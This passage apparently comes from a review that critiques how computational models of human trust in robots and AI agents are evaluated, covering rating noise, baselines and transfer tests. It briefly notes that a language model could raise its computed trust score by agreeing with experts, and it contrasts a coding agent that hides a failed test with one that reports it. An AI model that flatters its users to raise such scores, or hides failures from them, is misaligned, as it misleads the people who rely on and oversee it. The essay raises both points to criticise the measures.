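At least one study has directly tested whether speech can be used to estimate trust. Li, Erickson and colleagues (2023) had people maintain a simulated space habitat with the help of a conversational agent whose reliability varied. Participants talked with the agent after each decision, and *It's Not Only What You Say, But Also How You Say It* reports on models trained to predict their trust ratings from these conversations. Word choice and the sound of the voice together predicted trust better than either did alone. But the agent prompted people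 to talk about trust, which users of an ordinary assistant seldom do. A tense voice might also reflect a hard task rather than low trust, just as sweating can.

Some systems define trust by agreement instead. *Trust-driven consensus reaching in human-AI hybrid large-scale group decision-making* describes a system in which experts and a language model rate the same options over several rounds. The system calculates each expert's trust in the model from the distance between their ratings, with a smaller distance meaning more trust. Suppose an expert rates three options 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the model rates them 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, so the average distance is 0.13. If the model responds to criticism by moving to 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the distance halves and calculated trust goes up, although the expert has not changed any ratings. A model that agreed with everything would get the highest possible score,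 even though the expert may trust a model less for changing its ratings so easily.

Language-model agents, which carry out tasks such as writing software, leave a richer record. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who at first accepts an assistant's code quickly, checks it more carefully after some errors, and relaxes again as it proves reliable. An estimator could track these shifts from the programmer's prompts, edits and checks. It would also have to account for why the programmer was checking, because a company may require a review of every change, and a trusted assistant may get the riskiest work, which calls for closer checking.

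The same paper draws on research about human teams to suggest that a single trust value may be too simple for such agents. People tend to keep relying on a capable partner who makes occasional mistakes, but they withdraw quickly if they suspect deception. If one coding agent reports a failed test and another hides the same failure, a model that counts successes and failures would record one failure for each. But a programmer who discovers the hidden failure may stop using the second agent altogether.

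## How strong is the evidence that these models measure trust?

Researchers have become much more interested in these models, but their testing methods have not kept up. Vinanzi and colleagues searched three databases for studies from 2013 to 2023 that gave a robot or software agent a mathematical model of trust. They began with 1,916 papers and kept 101, including three from 2013 and 19 from 2023. They excluded papers with no quantitative model or no experiment, so purely theoretical work does not explain the gaps they found.

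About half of the 101 studies concern only people's trust in robots. The rest include a robot's trust in others, usually people, and ten of them model trust in both directions. The totals below cover all 101 studies, so they are only a rough guide to research on people's trust in robots.

Fifty-five studies used only computer simulation, 30 took place in real-world settings, 8 were online and 8 combined settings. "Real-world" usually meant a physical robot in a laboratory. One of the few exceptions collected trust data from people in a Tesla on a real road.

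The simulation figure overstates how many studies lacked human participants. Vinanzi and colleagues put OPTIMo and the two-person drone study by Guo and colleagues in this category, although people took part in both and only the drones were simulated. Other studies had no participants. In one, the researchers chose values for a robot's reliability, transparency and competence by hand, then checked what level of trust their equations produced. This can reveal a mistake in the equations, but it provides no evidence about people.

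### No common yardstick

The studies share no standard datasets, measures or baselines. About a quarter of them evaluate their work using the trust value their own model computes. This is reasonable when the model represents a robot's trust in a person, because the robot has no trust outside the model to compare that value with. It would be circular for a person's trust, and most studies of human trust use questionnaires instead. The largest group of studies measures task performance, usually by comparing the researchers' own system with and without trust.

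Vinanzi and colleagues count only two studies that compared a model with other published frameworks. One tested ways for robots to judge other robots, and the other was the test of OPTIMo against older regression methods. The count is slightly too low, because Guo and Yang, whose study is also among the 101 studies, compared their model with both OPTIMo and Lee and Moray's equation.

OPTIMo did better than Lee and Moray's equation when Xu fitted both to each person, but worse on Guo and Yang's data. The results probably differ because Xu had few ratings for fitting the equation, while Guo and Yang left out the behavioural evidence that OPTIMo normally uses. A shared dataset with frequent ratings and a full record of behaviour would allow a fairer comparison.

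### Ratings as the standard

Nearly all the error figures for models of human trust measure how far a model's prediction is from a person's rating of their own trust. These ratings are the best standard available, but they have problems.

Many scales are coarse. On a seven-point scale, neighbouring answers are about 17 points apart when converted to a scale from 0 to 100. Even a model that knew someone's trust exactly would have a typical error (RMSE) of about 5 points, simply because the person has to round to the nearest answer. People may also give different ratings on different occasions when their trust is the same. If this random variation has a standard deviation of 6 points and the model's own error is 4, the measured error will be

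√(6² + 4²) = 7.2

An error of 7.2 could equally come from a worse model and perfectly consistent ratings. To tell which is the case, researchers would have to measure how consistent the ratings are, for example by asking for a second rating after an interval in which nothing happened.

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) used a type of hidden Markov model to estimate the chance that a person's trust was high, and compared the estimates with trust ratings from 1 to 10. The researchers first averaged both over sets of three trials, which reduces noise but makes the test easier and hides any change within a set. The median estimate rose with the rating, and they concluded that the hidden state can be interpreted as trust. The result supports that interpretation, but it would also fit a hidden state that represented satisfaction or the robot's perceived reliability, since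 both probably rise and fall with trust ratings. A rising median also gives little information about how far off the estimate is for any one person.

Asking people to rate their trust can also affect their ratings. People who expect the question may look for something to base their rating on and think about their trust more than they otherwise would. Researchers could measure this by asking only half the participants for ratings and checking whether the two groups rely on the machine differently.

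Trust ratings can also diverge from what people do. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2020) asked people in an online survey whether they would hand over control to a simulated drone. Overall self-reported trust was not enough to determine whether they delegated a task, even though it correlated strongly with how they perceived the drone's capability and intentions. A model that predicts trust ratings well could therefore still predict poorly whether someone will accept help.

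Part of the difficulty is that a general question about trust is too broad. Soh and colleagues gave participants a standard questionnaire about their overall trust in a robot and also asked how much they trusted it with particular tasks. The overall score correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in tasks of the same type and difficulty as those participants had just watched, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in tasks of a different type. People seem to answer the general question largely based on their latest experience.

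Reliance depends on much besides trust, so it is not a better standard. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) tries a different one, training its models on people's preferences about how a robot moves, such as how fast it goes and how close it comes. Preferences are easier to act on than a trust score because the robot can move as the person prefers. But someone may prefer a slower robot because it is less noisy, so researchers still need to show that these preferences are linked to trust.

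### When people choose when to rate

Letting people rate their trust whenever they like avoids interrupting them at fixed times. In the slider experiment by Dekarske and colleagues, 65 participants, mostly students, directed a robot arm in a simulated space station. The arm placed four coloured cubes on a rack in each of ten trials. One control program, "Gamma", always put the cubes in the right place, and another, "Echo", was wrong half the time. The screen showed which program was running. Participants were free to ignore the slider.

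Participants adjusted their trust rating during only 556 of the robot's 2,061 cube placements (27%), most often during the last placement of a trial. At any given moment, they were about seven times as likely to adjust it after the robot had put the cube down as before. For the last cube, when they had no next cube to watch, they were about ten times as likely to adjust it after as before. Whether the robot placed the cube correctly had little or no effect on when they adjusted the rating. When asked afterwards what had changed their trust, 85% mentioned accuracy or where the cubes went.

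The timing of a rating therefore mainly reflects when people had seen enough to judge, which may be some time after their trust began to change. A model that matched each rating to the robot's movements in the same second would often misidentify the cause.

A missing rating also isn't evidence that trust has stayed the same. Dekarske and colleagues analysed only placements that included a rating, so they can't say why people gave none during the other 1,505 placements. Some participants may have been satisfied with the slider where it was, and others may have been busy or forgotten about it. Guo and Yang describe users reporting trust when they choose, but they tested their model with ratings at regular intervals. If real users rate mostly after striking events, the model would receive a less representative sample than it did in the test.

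How people are asked to rate their trust may affect how fast it appears to change. In Dekarske and colleagues' experiment, where people chose when to rate, ratings rose by 16 points on average with Gamma and fell by 15 with Echo. In the picture-memory experiment, which required a rating after every trial, average steps ranged from 1 to 5 points. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but people who choose when to rate probably combine several small changes into one rating or skip moments when nothing seems worth reporting. Designers should be cautious about fitting a model to one kind of rating and using it with the other.

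One participant moved the trust slider to see whether the robot would react. The robot didn't, but trust-aware automation would, so its users would have a reason to report whatever trust level gets them the behaviour they want.

### Repeating the last rating

A low error can be misleading even if the ratings are perfect. Because trust usually changes slowly, a person's last rating is already a good prediction of the next one. Suppose a supervisor reports trust of 70 on trial 10, and two methods predict the next five ratings:

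| Trial | Reported trust | Last rating repeated | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 71 | 70 | 74 |
| 12 | 72 | 70 | 75 |
| 13 | 68 | 70 | 71 |
| 14 | 69 | 70 | 72 |
| 15 | 70 | 70 | 73 |

The model has an error of 3 points out of 100, compared with only 1.4 for repeating the last rating. But the model follows every rise and fall, including the drop on trial 13, while repeating the last rating can never predict a change. The model would therefore be more useful for a drone that has to detect when its supervisor loses trust. Researchers should report a model's error beside that of repeating the last rating, along with how well the model predicts changes.

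By a rough calculation, repeating a person's last trust rating until they give the next one would produce an error of about 5.8 points. This assumes that they give a rating every ten trials, that the machine is right 80% of the time, and that trust rises by 1.5 points after each success and falls by 4.2 after each failure, close to the averages in the picture-memory experiment. Guo and Yang's model had an error of 7.2 with ratings at the same interval. Their model might still be more accurate than repeating the last rating on their own data, because their participants worked on a different task and some had trust that swung widely, which would make the last rating less accurate too. But an error of 7.2 is not, on its own, evidence that the model adds anything to the ratings it receives.

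Soh and colleagues tested the closest equivalent to this baseline in the main studies, a constant-trust model that assumes watching the robot does not change trust. Their best model's error was more than a third lower. This is evidence that their model predicts change, but the test favoured it because participants rated their trust immediately after seeing two successes or two failures, when trust is most likely to have changed. Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison for the table-clearing robot, but they predicted interventions rather than trust ratings.

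Several studies of behaviour and bodily signals compare their models with the average rating instead. As the example of Ana and Ben showed, a model can beat that average just by learning who tends to give high ratings. Such a model would do badly compared with simply predicting that each person will repeat their last answer.

### A ladder of tests

Tests of these models vary in difficulty. The easiest only check whether a model can fit data its developers have already seen. In the hardest, researchers measure whether people and machines do better when the model's estimate controls something. The table sorts the main models by how their developers tested them with people, and some appear more than once.

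| Test | Models | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the same data | Lee and Moray's equation; Gao and Lee's model; Guo and colleagues' team model | A more flexible model fits better even if its extra parts mean nothing |
| Other or later trials, same people | OPTIMo (Xu); Williams and colleagues; Jeevanandam and Jain; Akash and colleagues' brain and skin classifier; Rindfuss and colleagues | The model may have learned each person's habits |
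| New people | Guo and Yang; the Kalman filter for drivers; Kintz and colleagues; Richardson and colleagues; Soh and colleagues | Guo and Yang's model needs ratings from each new person, and the Kalman filter's test had only four |
| New tasks | Soh and colleagues | Each person had watched the machine do only two tasks |
| New settings | Guo and Yang's Beta model, in Bhat and colleagues' house search | The researchers fitted it again |
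| Benefit when the estimate controls a system | Chen and colleagues' table-clearing robot; Akash and colleagues' transparency controller; Mangalindan and colleagues' grocery robot; Xu's trust-seeking robots | Trials seldom include a simple rule that ignores trust |

Most of the models are on the second and third rungs, but researchers sometimes describe them as if they were higher. Williams and colleagues write that their average and group models can now be used to predict the trust of unknown individuals in real time, but their main test used the same people whose data they had used to fit the models. They did not use the estimate to adjust the robots' behaviour, and leave that to future work.

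Moving to a new setting is a hard test for these models because an equation can transfer when its numbers do not. Bhat and colleagues, for example, had to fit the Beta model's weights again for their house search. Lee and Moray's equation is also limited because, as Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues point out, it needs measures of performance and faults, which the pasteurization plant supplied and other settings may not. A hospital that bought a trust estimator developed in a driving simulator would at best get a promising form of equation, and would still need to fit the numbers to its own setting.

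Xu's doctoral work went further than most. After building OPTIMo, Xu developed robots that behave more conservatively when they lose a person's trust, and tested them first with a simulated drone and then in a field trial with people riding in a self-driving electric vehicle. The thesis reports efficiency gains from these trust-seeking robots, but the same conservative behavior might have helped even without a trust estimate.

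A model can do well on a later test without doing well on the earlier ones. Chen and colleagues' robot earned more points with a planner that modelled trust, even though trust had barely improved their predictions of when people would intervene. Better task performance is therefore weak evidence that a model measures trust accurately. Nor does a poor error score on an earlier test prove that an estimate is useless.

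### Is a rough estimate good enough?

Engineers can reply that a machine rarely needs to measure trust exactly, because a rough estimate may be enough to choose between a few actions.

The grocery robot, which asks for help with a hard object unless the chance of high trust is above about 0.73, shows how forgiving such a choice can be. Suppose the true chance is 0.8 and the robot estimates 0.6. It asks for help, which earns 1 point, when it should have tried, which earns 1.18 points on average under high trust and 0.54 under low trust. The mistake costs

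0.8 × 1.18 + 0.2 × 0.54 − 1 = 0.05 points

If the true chance had been 0.5, the same estimate of 0.6 would have lost no points, because the robot would have asked either way. The robot would lose as much as a third of a point on one object only if its estimate were badly wrong, such as 0.9 when the true chance was 0.2. Errors near the threshold lose little because the two actions are worth nearly the same there, and most errors far from it don't change the decision.

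A model with an error of 10 or 15 points may still be useful, so the error alone is not a reason to dismiss it. If the estimate only has to be useful, however, it doesn't need to represent trust. The designer then needs less evidence that it measures trust, but has to show that it leads to better decisions than a simpler signal, such as whether the person intervened last time.

The reply works best for random errors, which affect different people at different times. An estimator that counts a habit as distrust will be wrong about the same person every time. A careful supervisor who always keeps a hand on the joystick might get a request for help with every hard object, however much she trusts the robot. The loss in points would be small, but the scoring does not include her annoyance, and an average over all users would hide it. Designers who rely on a rough estimate therefore need to check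 how often it leads to the wrong action for each person, as well as its average distance from the ratings.
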